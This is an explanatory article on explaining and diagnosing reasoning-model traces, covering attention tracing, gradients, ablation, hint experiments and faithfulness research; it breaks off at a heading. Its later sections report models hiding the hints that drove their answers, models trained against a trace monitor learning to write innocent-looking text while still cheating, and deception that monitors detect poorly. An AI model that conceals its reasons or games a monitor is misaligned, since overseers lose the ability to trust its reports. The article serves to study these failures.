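# Explaining and diagnosing the reasoning of large reasoning models: attention tracing, gradients, ablation and prompt design

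## Reasoning traces and what it means to explain one

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a symbol. A reasoning model, which many papers call a "large reasoning model", is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. A trace is the chain of thought that a model writes for one question. Traces are long. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens across twenty traces on ten hard mathematics problems, all from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of more than 15,000 tokens on mathematical questions for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family.

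Explaining a trace means working out which parts of it, or of the question, led the model to write some later part. People want to do this for right answers, to learn which few of 144 sentences mattered, and for wrong ones, to find the sentence that introduced the error. How models came to write traces gives some reason for caution about reading the explanation directly from the text, even though a trace looks like a worked solution.

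### From prompted traces to trained ones

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained chains of thought without any training. They placed eight worked examples before the question, each with a question, a written-out solution and an answer, and the model then wrote out its own steps before answering. With PaLM, a Google model of 540 billion parameters, accuracy on the GSM8K benchmark of mathematical word problems rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. Two control experiments tested what the steps contributed. Accuracy stayed near the baseline when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, so extra tokens alone did not help. It also stayed near the baseline when the steps came after the answer, too late to influence it.

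The same paper already described the chain as a window on the model's behaviour that could help people debug it, but cautioned that fully explaining the underlying computation remained an open problem. It also examined 50 wrong answers from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. In 46% of them, the chain was almost right except for a calculation error, a confusion of symbols or a missing step. The other 54% contained major errors of understanding or coherence. A single bad line in an otherwise good solution is easier to diagnose, but such cases were slightly less common in this small sample. When a program recomputed every equation and carried the corrected results forward, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%, which also suggests that calculation errors alone explained few of the failures.

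Prompting of this kind did not help small models and harmed most of those below 10 billion parameters. Reasoning models produce traces at far smaller sizes, without the user having to request them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the fullest public account of how this came about. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B mirror its training recipe.

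DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score on its outputs. Strictly speaking someone did ask for the reasoning: a fixed template instructed the model to reason between one pair of tags and to answer between another. The template left the content of the reasoning open. For each question the model wrote 16 outputs, and simple rules gave each output *i* a reward *r*ᵢ for a correct final answer and for correct use of the tags. The training algorithm then converted the rewards into advantages:

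Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose all 16 outputs use the tags properly and four reach the right answer. Each of the four gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58, and training makes outputs like the four correct ones more probable. Over the whole run, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The outputs also grew longer and began to include passages in which the model reconsiders earlier work. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) observes that these passages often begin with "wait" or "alternatively".

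Training assigns the advantage to the whole output, so it reinforces a step that was false or had no effect on the answer as much as the steps that led to a correct answer. The reward doesn't depend on whether the text matches the computation that produced the answer. Readability was a separate goal. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so for R1 the developers added training examples in a conversational style and a reward for keeping to one language. They kept that reward although it slightly lowered performance, because people preferred the result. R1's traces therefore read well partly because the developers trained it to write readable ones.

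Most research on the internals of reasoning models uses the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill models rather than R1-Zero or R1, which are very large. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that DeepSeek made the distilled models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models, including versions with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples curated with R1. This stage did not include reinforcement learning. The distilled models learned to imitate traces that another model had produced, so experiments are needed to establish whether they use their traces the way R1 uses its own.

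### An example with one wrong step

Consider an invented question. A tank holds 40 litres and drains at 3 litres a minute for 8 minutes; how much remains? A model writes the following trace and answer:

- S1: The drained volume is the rate times the time.
- S2: 3 × 8 = 26.
- S3: 40 − 26 = 14.
- Answer: 14.

The correct answer is 16, since 3 × 8 is 24. S2 is the origin step, the one that introduced the error. S3 also contains a wrong number, but its arithmetic is correct and only its premise is false. A reader who checked only the result might notice the error at S3 or at the answer, but correcting either line alone would leave the mistake in S2. This is easy to see in three steps, but not in 144 sentences, some of which repeat or revise others. Most methods for explaining traces rely on a few quantities that the model computes along the way.

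### Probabilities, attention weights and gradients

At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. One run of the network over a text is a forward pass. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and because products of many small numbers are awkward, researchers take logarithms and add:

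log P(S3) = log P(token 1 | question, S1, S2) + log P(token 2 | question, S1, S2, token 1) + …

A log probability of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean less likely text. If the model gives the answer "14" a probability of 0.9 with the full trace and 0.3 with S2 deleted, the log probability falls from −0.11 to −1.20. This drop of about 1.10 is one possible score for the importance of S2.

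Each token starts as a vector of numbers, called its embedding, and a stack of layers updates the vector at every position. Attention heads, which work in parallel within each layer, move information from one position to another. The 14-billion-parameter model that Bogdan and colleagues studied has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads in all. For every position, a head computes an attention weight on that position and on each one before it. The weights are never negative and sum to one, and the head mixes information from those positions in proportion to their weights. Just before the model writes its answer, a head might put a weight of 0.6 on the "14" in S3 and 0.05 on the "26" in S2.

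Attention tracing means using attention weights to infer which earlier text a model drew on. A weight gives a position's share of the mixture, but not what that share contained or whether later layers used it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) accept this limit in *From Reasoning to Answer*, a study of three distilled models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. After finding strong attention from answer to reasoning, they altered the models' internal activations to test whether the answer actually depended on the reasoning.

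A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes as another changes by a very small amount. Gradient saliency applies this to text, scoring an earlier passage by how sensitive the probability of a later one is to small changes in its embeddings. In the version used by Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, the influence of step *i* on a later step *j* is

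I(i, j) = ‖ ∂(sum of the token probabilities in step j) / ∂(embeddings of step i) ‖

The double bars stand for the size of the gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Size has no sign, so a high score for S2 would show that S3 is sensitive to it, but not whether S2 made S3 more or less likely. The gradient also describes the effect of slight changes to an embedding, and a slightly altered embedding corresponds to no actual word, so a gradient taken at "26" may poorly predict the effect of replacing it with "24".

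Some methods compare entire distributions, for which the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × log [P(a) / Q(a)], summed over all possible outcomes a

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as Q gives lower probability to outcomes that are common under P. Suppose the model ends at 16 in 90% of runs and at 14 in 10% when it generates its second step afresh each time, but at 16 in 20% and at 14 in 80% when S2 is fixed as written. The divergence is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Swapping the distributions gives about 1.36, so a study has to state which one comes first. Either value indicates that S2 shifts the answers a great deal but not in which direction, so one has to look at the answers to see that the shift is towards the wrong one.

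### Why a trace is both output and input

Attribution here means scoring how much each earlier token or step contributed to a chosen later output. The idea predates reasoning models, and its standard use is on models with a fixed input and a single output. In a classifier that labels a photograph, for example, each pixel gets a score, and the label is the only output to explain.

A trace has no such fixed division. S3 is an output if one asks why the model wrote "40 − 26", and an input if one asks why it answered 14. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) start from this observation and extend older local explanations, which concern one output for one input, to text in which earlier outputs become inputs. Bogdan and colleagues similarly object to analysing a reasoning model through a single forward pass, since the token it produces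 becomes input to the next pass. An explanation of how the final pass arrived at "14" could be completely accurate and still go back no further than S3, where the number is already written.

The number of relations between sentences also grows. A trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs of an earlier and a later sentence, and one sentence can influence another through any of those between them. The model also samples its tokens at random, so the trace is one of many it could have written for the same question. An explanation can address what mattered in this particular trace or what tends to matter when the model works on this question, and the answers may differ.

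### Choosing the target, the unit and the kind of effect

The target is the output one wants to explain. For the tank, the obvious choice is the model's answer, 14, but the target could also be the probability of the correct answer, 16, or S3. The choice can reverse a result. Nikankin and colleagues call a step important if removing it prevents the model from reaching the correct answer, so they kept only traces that ended correctly. By that definition S2 could not count as important, because its trace never reaches 16 and deleting S2 might well help the model get there. With 14 as the target, S2 may be the most important step. Both results are accurate, but only the second helps someone looking for an error.

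An explanation also depends on how the method scores the target. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues use the log probability of the words the model wrote. *Thought Anchors* uses a divergence that covers every alternative the model could have produced, so it can detect changes in the probabilities of continuations that are not in the trace.

The unit is the piece of text that receives a score. Scores for single tokens are precise, and for S2 they could in principle separate the faulty "26" from the harmless "3 × 8", but a trace of 4,208 tokens yields 4,208 scores, few of which mean anything alone. Bogdan and colleagues argue for using sentences, because a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several steps. They also sort sentences into eight categories by function. "Step" here usually means a sentence or something close to it. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues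 let the user choose the units and include parts of the question among them, which is useful because a model can get an answer wrong by misreading "3 litres a minute" as easily as by multiplying badly.

A log probability summed over a long sentence is generally more negative than one summed over a short sentence, regardless of content, so AttriCoT, the method of Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, takes the mean over tokens when it measures effects. Dividing the trace into different units can also change the ranking. If S2 and S3 formed a single unit, any method would assign the error to that unit and could not separate the step that introduced the error from the step that inherited it.

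It remains to settle what counts as an effect. The direct effect of a step on a target is its influence while the steps between them stay fixed. The total effect is its influence when the steps between them may change as well. Write *s* for the step as it stands, *s′* for an altered version, *a* for the target and *m* for the steps in between. Then, for a given question and given earlier steps:

Direct effect = log P(a | s, m) − log P(a | s′, m)

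Total effect = log P(a | s) − log P(a | s′), where P(a | s) = Σ P(m | s) × P(a | s, m), summed over all the ways the model might continue

Let *s* be S2 as written and *s′* the corrected line, 3 × 8 = 24. If S3 is kept as "40 − 26 = 14", the model will probably still answer 14 because S3 already contains that result, so the direct effect of S2 on the answer is close to zero. If the model can rewrite S3, it will probably write "40 − 24 = 16" and answer 16, so the total effect is large. An analyst who measured only direct effects on the answer would blame S3 and miss the origin step, S2. Direct effects describe single links, such as S2 to S3 and S3 to the answer, so tracing the whole path requires joining those links.

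Total and direct effects call for different experiments. When a researcher has the model regenerate a step and everything after it many times, the changes in its answers reflect the step's total effect, which is how Bogdan and colleagues interpret their own resampling results. Blocking a step while leaving the rest of the text unchanged is meant to measure the direct effect. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues use slightly different categories: causes among the model's internal representations, causes acting on the distribution of possible traces, and causes within one given trace. They study only the last, partly because it requires only forward passes and no new text. Their results come from four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. Scores from these different experiments are not interchangeable, even when they are all called "importance".

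### Faithful, plausible and diagnosable

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what caused the output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a reader. An unfaithful explanation can still be plausible. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) break faithfulness into four requirements for a trace. First, its steps should be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its negation would affect the conclusion. Second, the conclusion should depend causally on the reasoning, which rules out a justification written for an answer already reached on other grounds. Third, the trace should be complete, disclosing every critical cause but not necessarily every internal operation. Fourth, the reasoning should be sound by the standards of its field, such as logic or law.

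Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but they then call all four requirements, including soundness, jointly necessary. For diagnosing errors, soundness has to be optional, because requiring it would exclude every faithful record of a mistake. The tank trace, for example, is unsound at S2, but if the model really did carry 26 forward into the subtraction, the trace faithfully records how it came to answer 14.

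This literature uses the word "faithful" for both reasoning traces and attributions. For Barez and colleagues, the trace is the explanation and should match the model's hidden computation. An attribution is also an explanation, and its scores should match the model's behaviour. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues test this with a perturbation curve, which plots how the target's probability falls as the highest-ranked steps are removed one after another. An attribution could do well on this test even if the trace it describes leaves out a decisive cause, because the scores cover only the text included in the analysis.

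A trace is diagnosable if an analyst can locate the step that caused a wrong answer and change the answer by correcting that step. The analyst can locate the step partly by checking the logic. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that uses a language model to label the function of each step and build a tree of premises. In the tree for the tank problem, S3 would depend on S2 and on the 40 litres given in the question. S3 follows from its premises but S2 does not, so the search ends at S2. To test whether correcting S2 changes the answer, the analyst replaces 26 with 24, lets the model continue, and checks whether it now answers 16.

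The experiment can fail even where the logic is clear. Suppose the model had written "3 × 8 = 26" in S2 and then "40 − 24 = 16". Any reader would see the error in S2, but it had no effect because the model got the correct product from somewhere other than its own text. Barez and colleagues call this silent error correction. Or suppose the model still answers 14 after S2 is repaired, perhaps because 14 appears in a hint elsewhere in the prompt. In that case, the visible mistake in the trace did not cause the wrong answer.

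## Reading the trace, and how far to trust it

Reading the trace is the cheapest way to explain an answer. It requires no access to the model's weights, and another language model can do it in bulk. For *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) paid $48.99 to have Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judge 10,276 traces, about half a cent each. A reader can check whether each line is true and whether it follows from earlier lines, but can't tell from the text alone whether the model used a line or whether something absent from the trace determined the answer.

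Even line-by-line checking has limited reliability. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) had models reread their own solutions in a separate chat and look for clearly illogical steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 questions in which people had confirmed such a step, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56. DeepSeek-R1 flagged both of its confirmed cases and 34 of the other 170. There were very few confirmed cases, and some of the extra flags may mark real faults of another kind. Still, an analyst who followed up every flag would spend most of their time on steps that nobody had confirmed as errors.

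Omissions are a harder problem because even careful reading cannot reveal a cause that the trace leaves out. To measure how often traces omit a cause, researchers plant one themselves.

### The hint experiment

The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks it again with a hint pointing to a wrong option. The experimenter keeps only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option, and counts how many of those traces mention the hint. For the tank, the hint might be that a professor believes the answer is 14. If the model answers 16 without the hint and 14 with it, the hint probably caused the change, and a trace that presents 14 as the result of arithmetic alone has left out a cause.

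Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the written explanations never mentioned the ordering. Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

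Those two percentages became the standard evidence against trusting traces, although they describe only two models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The 498 questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Five of the hints added text to the prompt:

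- a Stanford professor's opinion;
- a claim that the model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation;
- an answer key inside metadata tags;
- the answer that an automated grader supposedly expected;
- an answer supposedly taken from a database without authorisation.

These five hints produced 10,276 switched answers. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified 69.7% of the traces as acknowledging the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young offers three possible reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judge applied a broader criterion.

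Inferring influence from one run with the hint and one without can also count influence where there was none, because small changes to a prompt can change an answer, and some of those changes land on the hinted option by coincidence. There is then no influence to report, but a trace that doesn't mention the hint is still counted as an omission. Young's sixth hint gives a rough idea of the scale. It moved the target option to position A without adding any text, and only 186 of its 5,976 runs switched to the target. Coincidences on that scale would matter little among the 3,232 switches after the database hint, but more among the 650 after the claim about an earlier conversation, which also had the lowest acknowledgement rate, at 35.5%.

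*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower rate, with responses from 11 open and closed models mentioning the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. This figure isn't comparable with the rates above because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and so had less reason to mention it. When a follow-up question asked the models whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had perceived the hint and chosen not to report it. The follow-up is weak evidence for that, because a model asked about a hint can look for one in the original question, which is still in the conversation. Mehta's control gives further reason for doubt. Instructing models to report any hints raised the rate of mention to 100%, but the models also reported a hint in 68.2% of 220 trials that had none. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9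 percentage points.

The answer shown to the user often includes a short justification, but diagnosing an error from that alone leaves out much of what the model wrote in its trace. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched traces and answers for hint-related keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint. The keywords appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

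### The rate depends on the judge

All these percentages depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 traces. A set of 38 text patterns, which looks for phrases such as "the professor suggested", found an acknowledgement in 74.4%. A pipeline that sent the unmatched traces to a panel of three language models found one in 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the trace showed that the answer depended on the hint, so a passing mention was not supposed to count, and it found an acknowledgement in 69.7%.

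Most of the disagreement comes from particular hints:

| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, pipeline | Acknowledged, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer key in metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader's expected answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised database access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

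When the hint was a professor's opinion, the pipeline and Sonnet 4 agreed on 56.5% of traces. Two classifiers with the same overall rates would agree on about 53.7% by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement. In nearly all the disagreements, the pipeline passed a trace that Sonnet 4 failed (883 traces, against 2 the other way). These traces typically seem to mention the professor and then argue for the option on other grounds. Whether that counts as disclosure depends on the purpose. A reader learns that the hint was there, but gets the wrong reason for the answer if the professor's opinion decided it.

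The choice of classifier also changes which models look trustworthy. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 with the pipeline but seventh with Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. Young did not check the classifiers against human labels, so nobody knows which ranking is closer to the truth. Young reports an overall text-pattern rate of 74.4%, but the rates listed for the separate hints work out to about 82%, so the comparison between the pipeline and Sonnet 4 is safer. The 39% and 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 may also differ because the two studies used different judges, and the gap is weak evidence about the model until both use the same one.

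### Does leaving out the hint make a trace unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues conclude from the hint experiments and related work that a trace is not enough to explain a model's answer unless another test confirms it. A trace that omits a decisive hint fails their requirement of completeness. They also describe a case in which the trace left out the hint's influence and contained a false step. A prompt posed a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation with an intermediate value of 0.8 that led to 4. Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal computation and found that the model had worked backwards from 4 and produced 0.8 because it gave that answer. A reader of the trace would find the error at 0.8 but miss its cause, which was the answer suggested in the prompt.

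Models can leave out parts of their reasoning even without a planted hint. Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining something like a lookup table for approximate sums with a separate calculation. When asked how it got the result, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying. Barez and colleagues suspect that such mismatches are hard to avoid, because a network runs many computations in parallel and a written chain can describe at most one of them at a time. They acknowledge that the evidence on mechanisms comes mostly from smaller models.

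They also worry about how researchers use chain of thought in practice. They had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% of the papers built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's computation. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did. One of their examples is diagnosing a model's errors by reading its chain of thought.

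Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, answered an earlier version of this argument. They object that the hint experiment confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. Any short text about a large computation must leave things out, and a trace can omit the hint while its steps still help produce the answer. They first reproduced the usual result on three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, where at least 80% of switched answers had traces that didn't mention the hint. They then looked for signs that those traces affected the answer.

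One of their tests samples many traces for the same hinted question. Suppose *n* of them end in the hinted answer and *c* of those mention the hint. The chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen traces mentions it, averaged over questions, is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For the professor hint, one model, gemma-3-4b-it, reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16, and the other two stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava read the rise with *k* as a sign of incompleteness. The formula rises whenever *c* is above zero, however, whatever the reason for the mentions. If only 10 of 100 traces mention the hint, the value is 0.10 for one trace and about 0.84 for sixteen. The steep curve shows that the model sometimes mentions the hint, which is compatible with a model that usually doesn't disclose what drove its answer.

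Their mediation analysis is more persuasive. It separates the hint's influence into a part that goes straight from the prompt to the answer and a part that passes through the trace:

Direct effect = P(hinted answer | question with hint, original trace) − P(hinted answer | question, original trace)

Indirect effect = P(hinted answer | question, trace written with hint) − P(hinted answer | question, original trace)

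To measure the indirect effect, the model is given the question without any hint, followed by a trace it wrote when the hint was present. If the hinted answer becomes more likely, the trace must carry the hint's influence, whether or not it mentions the hint. For the professor hint, this effect was reliably above zero in all three small models and on all three datasets. For the answer in metadata tags, the direct effect was generally larger, so the trace looks more like a justification written for an answer already given. The evidence on reasoning models is thinner because Zaman and Srivastava tested only one, Qwen-3-32B. In that model, the professor hint had a clear indirect effect on one of two datasets, and the metadata hint had a negative one on both. Their automatic judge of whether a trace mentions the hint was also poor, with 36% precision and 31% recall, though two of their other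 tests gave the same findings when limited to traces without any of the hint's words.

The mediation result is evidence that traces affect the answer, but reading a trace is still not enough to diagnose an error. Suppose the professor's opinion leads the model to write "3 × 8 = 26" in the tank problem, and the model then subtracts 26 from 40 and answers 14. The hint affects the answer through S2, and correcting S2 would probably change the answer. But a reader would blame bad multiplication and expect the mistake to recur in prompts that don't mention a professor. The current version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* cites the reply and accepts that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a trace that leaves out the hint's influence in this way should be called "unfaithful", and both sides recommend using causal tests alongside the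 text.

### Steps written after the answer has settled

A hint experiment gives one verdict for a whole trace, but a trace can also mislead about timing. The model may write as if it is undecided after it has settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). At successive points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. They cut the trace at that point and made the model answer at once. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and name the option the model had settled on, if any.

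On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU whose questions mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, and the text reader caught up only later. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning in between performative. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together. The researchers also measured the difference between how fast the probe and the text reader improved, which is near zero when they improve in step. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the harder questions only roughly halved the gap.

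Part of the gap may arise because the text reader could decline to name an option. A probe also shows only that information about the answer is present. The model might still use the later text to check its answer, and on another question that check might change the answer. In the smaller distilled models, the answer became readable later in the trace. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance on the recall questions and improved sharply only in the second half. Findings about performative text in the full DeepSeek-R1 therefore may not apply to the smaller models.

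In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a finer measurement on nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, including three distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers to get token probabilities. They counted the model as committed at a step if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the text had already stated that answer. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the two agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the 168,302 mismatches their detectors recorded, 58.0% were steps where the probability hardly changed while the text still read like deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost the same.

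The two studies have consistent results where they overlap. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Li and colleagues found agreement on 70% to 81% of steps for every model. Difficulty does not reliably predict agreement, though. On ProsQA, a planning benchmark, agreement never exceeded 37%, and the distilled 32-billion-parameter model answered 98.3% of the questions correctly while showing agreement on only 33% of steps. Li and colleagues also report that traces tend to match the internal timing least where chain of thought improves accuracy most, but this correlation depends heavily on ProsQA.

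Early settling is another reason a false line may not be the cause of the wrong answer that follows it. The logit-lens measurement cannot yet identify such lines in a failed trace, because it tracks the probability of the correct answer. In the tank problem, it would track the probability of 16, but an analyst wants to know at which step the model settled on 14.

### Giving one model's trace to another

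Another way to test a trace is to give it to a different model and see what answer that model reaches. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, did this with five models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took traces from one model, had OpenAI's o4-mini delete any explicit statement of the answer, and inserted them as the reasoning of other models. On 100 medical calculations from MedCalc-Bench, the models gave the same answer 66% of the time when they shared a trace, up from a baseline of 25%.

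Some of that agreement was on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B solved 45% of the problems with an empty trace and only 24% with traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. So the text contained faulty reasoning that another model could adopt. An analyst can test a failed trace by giving it to a second model without the final answer. If the second model reaches the same wrong result, the text is probably enough to produce the error and is worth searching for the step responsible. If the second model gets the right answer, the result is harder to interpret, because it may have repaired the mistake itself.

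The test can't show whether the first model relied on its own trace, since a justification invented afterward could lead other models to the same answer. Agreement also doesn't imply quality. After Pal and colleagues trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model further with reinforcement learning, agreement among the models that received its traces rose from 11% to 39%, but their average accuracy stayed at about 30%. In a survey, 15 researchers rated the traces that produced more agreement among models as clearer, and these ratings tracked agreement more closely than accuracy. The survey compared only four ways of producing a trace, so it is at most a hint that the traces people find convincing also tend to lead models to the same answer.

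### Faithfulness and monitorability

People also read traces to catch misconduct, such as a model planning to cheat on a test. A trace is monitorable to the extent that a reader can detect the behaviour in question from it. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness because, as Barez and colleagues note, a monitor can succeed as long as the trace contains some sign of bad intent, whatever else it omits. Diagnosing an error requires more information, because the analyst has to identify the particular step that caused the wrong answer.

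One argument for monitoring is that if a task is too hard for the model to solve without writing out intermediate steps, a plan to cheat at it should also appear in the text. The GPQA-Diamond results from Boppana and colleagues are consistent with this. Baker and colleagues found that traces revealed cheating by models in training. They also found that rewarding models for traces that satisfied the monitor taught them to write innocent-looking text while they continued to cheat, so monitoring can lose its value when developers use it as a training signal.

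Monitoring also works better for some behaviors than for others. Cornish and Rogers, whose result Young cites in *Lie to Me*, gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found a similar imbalance in Gemma 27B. Gemini 3 Flash read Gemma's reasoning about whether to be honest or to deceive, cut off just before the decision, and predicted the outcome. It was right for about 97% of the traces that ended in honesty but only about 53% of those that ended in deception, barely better than chance.

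## Tracing attention back to earlier steps

Attention weights give some evidence of which earlier lines a model used, and the text alone can't show this. Obtaining them from an open-weight model takes little compute, because one forward pass over the finished trace produces them all. But there are billions of them, and many of the largest have little to do with the reasoning.

### From token weights to a matrix of steps

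The analyst joins the question, the trace and the answer into one text, runs the model over it once and saves the attention weights. Fast implementations of attention usually discard these weights, so the analyst needs a slower one that keeps them. Each head produces a square matrix A, where A(t, u) is the weight that position *t* places on position *u*. For a 14-billion-parameter model and a trace of 4,208 tokens, this produces 1,920 matrices of about 17.7 million entries each, or about 34 billion entries in all.

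Readers can easily pick the wrong row of such a matrix. In the tank problem, the model computes the probabilities for the "14" in its answer at the position just before that token, so the row for that earlier position shows where the model was drawing information from when it chose the number.

The next step is to reduce tokens to sentences. Bogdan and colleagues average over every pair of tokens from two sentences:

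M(j, i) = mean of A(t, u) over all tokens *t* in sentence *j* and all tokens *u* in sentence *i*

Row *j* of the new matrix shows how much sentence *j* attends to each earlier sentence, and column *i* shows how much each later sentence attends to sentence *i*. For a trace of 144 sentences, each head's matrix shrinks to 20,736 entries.

Some methods sum the weights instead. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026), which detects hallucinations in traces, scores a step by the total attention from the final answer to its tokens. *ThoughtFold* (2026), which trains models to write shorter traces, takes the mean. The choice can reverse a ranking. For example, if a single number in a 30-token step receives a weight of 0.3 and the other tokens receive nothing, while each token in a five-token step receives 0.02, the sum ranks the long step first (0.3 against 0.1) and the mean ranks the short step first (0.02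 against 0.01). Sums favour long steps, and means can hide one decisive number in a long sentence, so someone looking for a wrong number should also check the largest single weights.

Many heads place much of their weight on the first token of the text, which is usually a marker with no information about the question. Researchers call this an attention sink, and Zhang and colleagues found it in all three distilled models they studied. The usual explanation is that a head's weights must sum to one, so when no token is useful to the head, the weight goes where it has little effect. The analyst excludes the first token and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one.

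Suppose, with invented weights, that the answer to the tank problem places 0.30 of its attention on the sink, 0.56 on S3, 0.07 on S2 and 0.07 on the question. Removing the sink and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 gives 0.8 for S3, 0.1 for S2 and 0.1 for the question. S3 therefore gets most of the attention, and the origin step S2 gets no more than the question does. S3 might attend strongly to S2, but the analyst would have to check the row for S3 separately.

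Rescaling also hides how much weight the sink took. A head with 0.98 on the sink, 0.016 on S3, and 0.002 each on S2 and the question rescales to the same 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, although it moved almost no information from those three places. It's worth recording the sink's weight next to the rescaled values.

Segment length also distorts attention totals. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 earlier tokens and 900 of them are in the trace, the trace gets a total of 0.9 simply because it is long. Zhang and colleagues found heads that behave roughly like this. One is head 22 in the first layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which attends almost uniformly to earlier tokens such as punctuation and prepositions. Dividing each segment's total by its number of tokens exposes such heads, because every segment then gets about the same score.

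### Choosing heads

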